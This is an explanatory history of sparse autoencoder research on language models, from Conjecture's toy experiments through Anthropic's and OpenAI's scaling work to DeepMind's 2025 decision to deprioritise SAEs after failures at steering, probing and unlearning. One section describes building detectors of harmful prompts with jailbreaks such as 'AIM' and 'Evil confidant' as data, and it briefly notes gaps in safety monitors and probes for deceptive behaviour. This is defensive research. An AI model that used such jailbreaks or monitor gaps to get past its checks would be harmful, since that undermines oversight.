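A person or another language model names a sparse autoencoder's latents, using labels such as "French" or "questions", after looking at the texts on which each latent is most active. The training doesn't provide these names, and each name is only a hypothesis about the latent.

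### From toy data to a one-layer model

The first widely read result was *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted it on 13 December 2022. They generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, then checked whether an SAE would find those directions. It found nearly all of them, even when the SAE's dictionary was several times too large. They had not expected such a simple method to work.

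Few later experiments could test SAEs as directly, because nobody knows the right directions in a real model. When the team trained SAEs on a small language model, the diagnostics differed so much from the toy results that the team could not tell whether the method had worked. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different latents. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reports that other researchers, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, had reproduced the toy result by June 2023.

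Sharkey later reviewed the post and called the language-model results underwhelming. He regretted a tentative estimate that a model with 256 activations per word might represent over 100,000 features, because many readers had taken it too seriously despite the warnings. He still expected SAEs to be a central method, but thought they probably didn't find the features that matter most to how a network functions.

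In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported better results on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. To measure how readable each latent was, they had GPT-4 describe it from texts that activated it, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

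On average the latents beat neurons, random directions and the directions found by PCA. They also beat independent component analysis (ICA), an older technique for separating mixed signals, but only in the earlier layers. In layer 4 the two were about equal, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than any alternative. The SAE also lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 40 equally likely next words instead of 25. They concluded that superposition in language models can be resolved, and hoped that a complete list of a model's features might one day guarantee that it would not behave dangerously. Their measurements supported only the much narrower claim that many SAE latents in small models are easier to describe than the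 alternatives.

*Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues trained and studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, concentrating on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where this latent is active, and 98% of those where it is strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and no single neuron had the same function.

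To find out whether such latents were typical, one of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The researchers also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. They could make little sense of its latents, except those that responded to single words, so the readable latents in the original model depended on something it had learned.

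Bricken and colleagues were much less sure how much of the model the latents explained. Replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss 21% as much as deleting the activations would have, so the SAE "recovered" 79% of the loss. A dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They advised readers to treat these numbers with considerable caution, and said they had looked for a satisfactory measure of success but hadn't found one. They trusted human judgement of readability more than any metric.

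### Larger models and a bridge

After sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produced readable latents in a one-layer model, three large laboratories spent much of 2024 studying whether they would also work in larger models. In an April update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs up and to do more basic science on them. The update contained some early signs of trouble. Steering with latents sometimes worked better than an existing method, but in other cases the team struggled to make it work. The team also warned that automated scoring of latents might have systematic biases.

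The same month, some of the team, including Rajamanoharan and Conmy, presented a new design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. It separated the decision to use a latent from the estimate of its strength, which removed the shrinkage. In models with up to seven billion parameters, the new SAEs needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality. In a blind test, people rated the interpretability of the new latents 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.26. The large gain on the standard metrics had therefore made the latents at most slightly easier to interpret.

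Anthropic published the best-known result of the period, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on 21 May 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about one million, four million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token (a word or word fragment), and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

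Many of the live latents were highly specific. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had learned only from text. Another responded to a misspelled variable in code but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues set this latent to a high value, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model responded to code with a real bug by giving the output that correct code would have produced.

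These experiments are good evidence that some latents influence the model in ways that match their descriptions, but they don't show that the dictionary was complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. They suspected they had missed most of the model's features, and that finding all of them with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

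For 24 hours that week, the public could talk to a version of the model with the bridge latent turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story. Willison (2024) called it "absurdly fun and weird" after it suggested Golden Gate as a name for a pet pelican, in a post on his technology blog also titled *Golden Gate Claude*.

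Anthropic described the change as "precise, surgical" and said it made the company more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work. The intervention was precise in that it changed one latent, but it affected almost every answer. The demonstration also had no baseline. Researchers could already steer models with a direction found by subtracting average activations on one set of texts from those on another, and visitors could not tell whether a bridge direction made this way would have worked just as well.

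OpenAI's main contribution came on 6 June, when Leo Gao and colleagues reported training an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The SAE kept a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. Reconstruction error fell smoothly and predictably as they enlarged the dictionary and lengthened the training run. They also ran some tests that didn't depend on reconstruction, such as checking whether the dictionary contained latents for concepts they expected to find. They inferred that SAEs could scale to the largest models. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

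That summer, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. It covers every layer of two of the company's open Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. The team measured sparsity and reconstruction quality but claimed little about usefulness, since the main purpose was to let researchers without a large budget study SAEs. Some of the most important criticism of SAEs came from people who used the collection.

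### Readable and useful

By the autumn of 2024, researchers had plenty of evidence that SAEs could find interpretable latents in large models and reconstruct activations fairly well from a few hundred of them, but little evidence that SAEs did practical tasks better than standard methods.

The early papers compared SAEs with baselines mostly on readability. Cunningham and colleagues went furthest beyond that by editing a model's activations to change which name it would use to complete a sentence. They needed to edit fewer SAE latents than PCA directions, which suggests that SAEs separate the relevant information more cleanly than PCA does, though only in one simple task.

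Templeton and colleagues compared a few latents with directions they computed from the difference between activations on contrasting examples. They could not interpret these directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases could not use them to steer the model as intended, even where steering with a latent worked. The comparison was unfair to the simpler method because they computed each direction from only the one or few examples that had been enough to locate the latent. They acknowledged this and left open whether SAEs had a compelling advantage in practice. A researcher who wants to detect harmful requests can usually collect hundreds of examples, and nobody had yet published a thorough comparison using that many.

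An SAE has an advantage over a probe when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, because it can find a concept that nobody thought to label. Testing this ability is harder than testing a classifier, which may be one reason the early papers relied so heavily on examples.

### The warnings of 2024

Public doubts began within five months of *Towards Monosemanticity*. On 22 February 2024, a post appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, about whether SAEs find a model's "true features". It drew 33 comments. On 5 March, Robert Huben, who had helped write the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, reported a test on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Other researchers had already shown that linear probes could read the position of the pieces from this model's activations. Huben's SAE found only nine of the 180 features that describe the board. The test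 was close to a direct comparison with a baseline, and the SAE did much worse, but readers could attribute the result to the unusual model.

On 29 March, Wes Gurnee warned about the errors in SAE reconstructions. He replaced activations in GPT-2, a small language model, with an SAE's reconstructions, and then with random points equally far from the original activations. If the errors were harmless noise, the two replacements should have had similar effects. Instead, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions at least about twice as much as the random points did in every layer. This suggested that the SAE was discarding something the model used, and that the usual measure of reconstruction error did not show this loss.

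Gurnee's warning turned out to be too strong. In September, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the comparison with a better baseline, using random changes that resembled the natural variation in the activations. The SAE's reconstructions were still imperfect, but their errors no longer looked unusually damaging.

David Chanin and colleagues posted their report on feature absorption to the forum on 25 September, and it has held up better. They looked for latents that respond to words beginning with a particular letter, a property that is easy to check. A latent that seemed to mean "begins with S" might fail to activate on "short", because a separate latent for "short" had absorbed the first-letter information. They found this in every SAE they tested, including those in Gemma Scope, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate it.

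The penalty on active latents encourages absorption. Suppose that "begins with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. Using both latents incurs a penalty of 2*λ*. A single latent that points halfway between them can give the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41*λ*. Since "short" always begins with S, the SAE can merge them without making the reconstruction worse. A safety monitor that relied on a latent for harmful intent could have similar gaps, which the latent's most active examples would not reveal.

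The 2023 paper contained the first signs of this. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their Arabic latent did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", where another latent did. They took this to mean that the two latents each covered part of the Arabic text. They mainly wanted to rule out mixed meanings, so they checked more carefully whether the latent fired only on Arabic than whether it fired on all Arabic. Templeton and colleagues later said they had struggled to measure the second property at scale.

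The October 2024 test by Eoin Farrell and colleagues, one of them Arthur Conmy of DeepMind, came closest to a practical use. They tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biological knowledge, a task known as unlearning, and measured success with multiple-choice questions. Setting the relevant latents to zero did not work, so the researchers had to set them to negative values. Changing a single latent could remove some of the knowledge with few side effects outside biology. Removing more required changing many latents at once, which caused side effects at least as bad as those of an existing method that retrains the model. Although the latents had sensible descriptions and clear effects, the SAE gave no advantage over that method.

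LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, gives a rough idea of how much attention most of this work received:

| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report (Conjecture) | 13 Dec 2022 | 155 | 23 |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues) | 5 Oct 2023 | 289 | 22 |
| SAEs on the Othello model (Huben) | 5 Mar 2024 | 62 | 24 |
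| Reconstruction errors (Gurnee) | 29 Mar 2024 | 108 | 16 |
| Gated SAEs (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) | 25 Apr 2024 | 63 | 38 |
| SAEs on GPT-4 (Gao) | 6 Jun 2024 | 112 | 6 |
| Early access to Gemma 2 SAEs (DeepMind) | 19 Jul 2024 | 55 | 10 |
| Doubts about the theory of features (Smith) | 2 Aug 2024 | 235 | 29 |
| Better baseline for reconstruction errors (Lee and Heimersheim) | 6 Sep 2024 | 28 | 0 |
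| Feature absorption (Chanin) | 25 Sep 2024 | 74 | 19 |

*Points are readers' votes, which may have arrived long after the post.*

Readers paid attention to the critics. Gurnee's warning earned almost as many points as OpenAI's paper on GPT-4. The most popular post of 2024 in the table is an essay by Lewis Smith of DeepMind, who questioned the assumption that a network's computation consists entirely of separate features with one direction each. The post that corrected Gurnee got about a quarter as many points as his and no comments, so some readers probably still believe the stronger version of his claim.

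The index has no comparable figure for the unlearning test. Researchers responded to absorption by repairing the method, as others had after the criticisms of attention and contrast-consistent search. A study of absorption in toy models appeared within two weeks, and in December two groups presented "Matryoshka" SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to make general latents harder to absorb. These repairs were reasonable assuming that a better SAE would be useful, but few researchers had tested that assumption.

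### What the metrics could not settle

DeepMind's interpretability team later concluded that it had made serious tactical errors in 2024. It had taken up SAEs in the hope that they would make any activation readable to people. Looking back in late 2025, the team felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* (until about April 2024), it had learned little about whether SAEs could do this. It did learn that nothing broke when SAEs were applied to much larger models, and that some designs gave better reconstructions at a given sparsity.

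The team said this was because nobody knew how to interpret the reconstruction error. Zero error would have been ideal but was never realistic. Nobody could tell how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful for a particular job, or what a partial reduction meant.

Better scores were also weak evidence that SAEs reveal a model's real concepts, because engineers who work on a metric for months will usually improve it even if SAEs merely compress the model's activations. Gurnee's result and its correction show that how researchers interpreted an error also depended on which random changes they compared it with.

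The team said it had learned far more from tasks with a clear measure of success. These included unlearning, where the results were poor, and the probing experiment it published in 2025. It thanked many people, including the linguist Christopher Potts, for making similar points earlier.

The team's own papers from 2024 support this judgement, though a team that has changed direction has some reason to be harsh about its old approach. In the paper on gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that an SAE could score well on the standard metrics and still fail to be useful, and that there was no consensus on how to test usefulness. A month later, Templeton and colleagues similarly acknowledged that the quantity they were optimising was only a proxy for what they cared about. The leading teams had recognised the problem by the spring of 2024, but kept using the same metrics because they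 had no agreed replacement.

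## The negative results of early 2025 and DeepMind's announcement

In January and February 2025, five papers evaluated SAEs by measures other than reconstruction error and readable examples. Two compared SAEs with standard methods on practical tasks, and three examined whether SAE latents are the concepts that a model uses. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a failed experiment of their own in a forum post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, and announced that the team was moving effort away from SAEs. Eleven months earlier, Google DeepMind had named scaling up SAEs as one of the team's two main goals.

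### Steering with 500 concepts

The Golden Gate demonstration had no baseline. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with SAE latents to other steering methods on 500 concepts. It used the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. The concepts came from labels that a language model had already given to the SAEs' latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly matched it.

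The competing methods learned each concept from 144 short examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them to contain the concept, and the other half were ordinary replies from Gemma. The simplest method, difference in means, steers with the difference between the average activations on the two halves. Prompting places an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request, without editing Gemma's activations directly.

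Another language model judged each steered reply, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (*c*), how relevant it was to the request (*r*) and how fluent it was (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

*score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)*

A reply with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A model that talks about a bridge whatever the user asks therefore gets no credit. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, used five requests to choose the best one, and scored it on five others. In a separate test, they measured how well each method detects a concept in text.

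| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (the paper's own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen using the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

*Averages over two layers of each model, reported by Wu and colleagues. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing.*

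Prompting beat the SAEs on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half. Difference in means beat them on only 58.7%, and the SAEs steered better than linear probes. So the results are bad for nearly every method that edits activations, and only somewhat worse for SAEs than for difference in means.

When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick a latent, instead of trusting the automatic labels, the SAEs' detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that useful latents often existed but were mislabelled. Wu and colleagues accepted that the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss abstract ideas, contributed to the SAEs' poor performance. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later reported in *Steering LLMs?* that they achieved steering close to the level of fine-tuning after selecting and labelling latents more carefully. The detection test was also rather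 easy, since a classifier that merely counts words did about as well as the better-chosen latents.

### Readable latents in random models

Researchers had often treated high interpretability scores as a sign that an SAE had found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

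A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and used each description to judge whether the marked words in a text were the ones that activated the latent. The random models' scores were much closer to the trained models' scores than to those of a control, in which a trained model received random noise in place of words. The usual measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar for the random and trained models.

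Even a random network receives the same numbers each time it reads the same word, so an SAE can find a latent for that word. For example, one latent in an untrained model responded to "trainers". Such a latent is easy to describe and scores well, but researchers can't learn from it what training does to a model. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few words.

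Bricken and colleagues had noticed this difference in 2023 when they inspected the latents of their shuffled model by hand, but the automatic score didn't reflect it. The first version of the paper by Heap and colleagues concluded that SAEs may offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. A later version fits the evidence better. It says that the result doesn't imply this, only that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found complex, learned features.

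Smith and colleagues pointed out another weakness of the average score, which counts every latent equally however often it is active. An SAE could score very well by assigning most of its latents to specific pairs of words, even if it left most of the reconstruction to a few uninterpretable latents that are active nearly all the time. They recommended weighting each latent by how often it is active.

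### Different latents from the same data

If an SAE finds the concepts a model really uses, retraining it on the same model should produce the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the random initial weights.

Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairs so that their directions were as similar as possible overall, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,072 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia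 model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of these had clear descriptions, so they were not all noise.

The percentages depend a lot on the set-up. Longer training increased the overlap. Larger dictionaries reduced it, although many researchers had hoped that they would come closer to a complete list of a model's concepts. SAEs with the original penalty on active latents were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of the most active ones, the type OpenAI had used on GPT-4. Earlier studies of small SAEs with that penalty had found that more than 90% of latents in GPT-2 were shared.

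Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) also examined whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, by comparing SAEs of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. By canonical they meant unique, complete and atomic, so that no unit can be split into smaller ones. The paper dates from February 2025, but Paulo and Belrose had already cited it as an anonymous 2024 conference submission.

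To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a latent only repeats what the smaller SAE already represents, adding it makes the reconstruction worse, because the same information counts twice. If adding it improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing something. Latents that pointed in a new direction mostly improved the reconstruction. For GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size.

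This alone would only be a reason to train larger SAEs, but larger SAEs have a different problem. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger set even though it adds no information. (Feature absorption has a similar cause.)

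Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether such breakdowns made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's entries and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

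These breakdowns captured only 55% of the variance in the directions. They also don't rule out that the model uses Einstein as a single concept, since a concept can overlap with others and still have its own function. Still, the results leave no obvious reason to consider any one dictionary size correct. Leask and colleagues advised researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever works best for the task. By that standard, SAEs could still be useful if they did some task well.

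### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the thorough comparison between sparse autoencoders and probes that had been missing in 2024. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

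Each SAE probe was a linear classifier trained only on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were an ordinary linear probe and four other standard classifiers, all trained directly on the model's activations.

With so many SAEs available, some would beat the baselines on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the best validation score for each task, as someone without access to the test data would have to, and then measured it on the test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Under ordinary conditions, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes made the average test result slightly worse.

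The researchers had expected SAEs to help mainly when the data are poor, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to overfit. To test this, they cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of difficulty.

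They also ran eight out-of-distribution tests, in which the test data differ systematically from the training data, and SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One latent that seemed to stand for living rooms detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. Latents can generalise across languages, as the bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did, but a clear description does not guarantee that they will.

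Anthropic researchers had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues could not obtain the Anthropic team's dataset, but they tried the same technique, which uses the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in the prompt. This raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers let the ordinary probes combine information from the whole prompt too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

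Finally, they compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant, even though the designs had improved on the standard metrics over that period.

In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared when they found stronger baselines. They said they had really wanted SAEs to win, and that the results were "now substantially more negative" than in their post from a few months earlier. They also cautioned that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might help a probe only a little, in which case poor probing results would be little evidence about the list's quality.

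### Detecting harmful intent

DeepMind's team wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and had a clear measure of success. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. Smith and colleagues chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and focused on how well a detector works on kinds of prompts absent from its training data.

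They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety-testing dataset, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To some of the harmful requests they added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. They also wrote harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contains. A detector that only reacts to alarming words would misclassify these.

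The out-of-distribution test used different sources, including prompts that sound toxic but are innocent, as well as jailbreaks and disguises that the detectors had never seen:

| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role-play, a "cocky genius" character, a machine-generated suffix | "Evil confidant", a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Harmless requests about a harmful text | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
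| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The team put weaker jailbreaks in the training set, where jailbreaks varied in strength, to make the test harder. They read the activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and usually took each feature's highest value in the prompt.

An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and just over 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The team had not expected it to do so well on a task that seemed complicated, and suggested that developers could already use such probes to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

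Single SAE latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. The team suspected that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because their training data was general text, without the model's own replies in conversation. So the team fine-tuned the SAEs on conversations, and also trained new ones from scratch only on conversations. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

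Probes that combined around 20 latents worked better. They fitted the training data and did nearly as well on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks and disguises. The ordinary probe, which could use every activation, lost almost no accuracy there.

Another test helps explain the difference. The team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, without limiting the number of latents. Compared with a probe on the original activations, the AUROC fell by less than 0.003 on familiar data. On the out-of-distribution test, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with fine-tuned ones. On that test, the probe on the original activations ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in fewer than 1 of 1,000 pairs, while the probes on the reconstructions did so in about 40 to 50. So the SAEs discarded information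 that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but was useful for new ones.

### Why the team had expected the opposite

The prediction rested on a distinction between three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples and disappears with enough data. A spurious correlation holds throughout the training distribution but fails elsewhere, for example if all the harmful training examples happen to end in a bracket. The true signal holds everywhere. A probe with thousands of weights can easily learn spurious correlations. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE has a latent for each of them. If so, a probe limited to a few latents should find the true signal and have little capacity to learn anything else.

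After the experiment, the team saw several ways this argument could fail. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAEs might represent the right concepts badly or miss some of them. Or they might also have latents for the spurious patterns, so that limiting a probe to a few latents would not steer it toward the right ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true. Better training could fix a poor or incomplete SAE, but it would not help if the concept is not simple, and the experiment did not show which explanations were correct.

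A commenter on the post objected that the model might have a concept close to harmful intent that doesn't exactly match the benchmark's labels. An SAE that found this concept would then do worse on the benchmark than a probe trained on the labels, even though it described the model more faithfully. The commenter suggested avoiding this problem by using SAEs to predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request.

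### What DeepMind announced

The team said it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and would explore other directions. It thought SAEs were unlikely to be a "gamechanger" for interpretability any time soon and "plausibly never" would be. It judged related methods the same way, including transcoders, which imitate what a part of the model computes instead of re-expressing its activations. It speculated that interpretability researchers as a whole were "somewhat over invested in SAEs", because the large investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform the field.

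Smith and colleagues wrote in the announcement that they did not consider SAEs useless, that others should keep working on them, and that they would still use them as a tool. They asked for less work on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They praised Matryoshka SAEs, which had made substantial progress on feature absorption with a fairly small change to the training. They said they might return to SAE research if someone solved some of its main problems or they found an especially promising direction.

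They also said that their probing results were disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change. They relied as well on the steering results of Wu and colleagues, the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and the failed unlearning test of October 2024. The successes they knew of mostly involved narrow or artificial tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern used in programming. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing uses should be easier to find.

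A rough calculation shows how these failures add up. Suppose a researcher thinks SAEs are as likely to transform interpretability as not, and that each failure is 1.5 times as likely if they won't. One failure lowers the probability that they will from 50% to 40%. Four independent failures lower it to about 16%.

The four results were not fully independent, however. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, had also helped write the study of 113 datasets, and Arthur Conmy, another co-author of the post, had worked on the unlearning test. The steering benchmark, the study of 113 datasets and DeepMind's own experiment all relied mainly on Gemma Scope. A defect specific to those SAEs could have undermined all three, although the repeated experiments on Llama make that less likely. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also just found that linear probes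 beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### How much a failed task should count

Smith and colleagues found it "unexpectedly hard" to decide how far results on practical tasks should change their minds. They compared themselves to people with a hammer who are looking for a nail. A single success or failure may come from the choice of task, and even several successes might not justify the cost of training SAEs. They had also become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, which makes the failure to do so weaker evidence against SAEs.

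Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove bias from classifiers, pressed this point in an exchange that he copied into the comments. He argued that a probe on a few latents might not generalise better even if an SAE divided the activations perfectly into human concepts. In his view, the experiment tested a general claim about classification, that classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He also thought that when SAEs lose to a simple baseline, the result often reflects on interpretability as a whole more than on SAEs in particular, because nobody needs to look inside the model for a task that an ordinary classifier can do.

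Nanda replied that the probing experiment alone had not changed his mind so drastically, and that the team disagreed about how much weight it deserved. He would have been content if SAEs had come close to the linear probe. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because the model does not use harmful intent as a concept or because the SAEs were poor. Conmy accepted the broader conclusion and said he had become less hopeful about interpretability in general and was already working on it much less.

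Marks was right that the result doesn't show whether the dictionary was bad or the idea about probing was wrong. But the announcement was about how to use the team's time, and the distinction matters less for that decision. A team that wants to detect harmful prompts has little reason to train an SAE first when a probe that takes less compute does better, whichever explanation is correct.

### Finding faults in datasets

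SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its dataset. While looking for the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before running the main experiment, and were not sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

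The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs because researchers had used them to help clean the linear probe's training data. Without SAEs, the probe would presumably have generalised less well.

Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. One latent that was good at telling ChatGPT's writing from people's responded mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but it often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled for grammaticality. When the researchers had three large language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict differed from the official label on 25% of them.

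In both cases, however, they later found the same fault with an ordinary linear probe, by looking at the texts it responded to most strongly or the sentences where its predictions differed from the labels. SAEs kept a practical advantage, since public websites already list descriptions of their latents, and one SAE can reveal several faults while a probe gives a single score. The evidence supports SAEs as a convenient way to explore data, but it doesn't show that they find faults that simpler methods would miss.

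### How long it took

Counting in calendar months, the time from the main claims to the negative results and to the announcement was:

| Claim | Steering results (January 2025) | Probing on 113 datasets (February 2025) | DeepMind's announcement (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues (September 2023) | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) | 15 | 16 | 17 |
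| *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| SAE on GPT-4 (June 2024) | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The first public doubts appeared in February 2024, about five months after the paper by Cunningham and colleagues and 13 months before the announcement, so most of the delay came after someone had raised the problem. Early critics mostly questioned whether latents were a model's true features or whether reconstructions were accurate, and researchers could respond to either criticism by building a better SAE. It was harder to respond that way when SAEs lost to linear probes, particularly after Kantamneni and colleagues had found no clear gain from the newer designs.

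DeepMind's announcement came two months after the steering results and one month after the probing study of 113 datasets. The response was slower than it looks from these dates, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan knew the probing results before the paper came out. The team took five months from the unlearning test of October 2024, and in that time it also designed and ran its own experiment.

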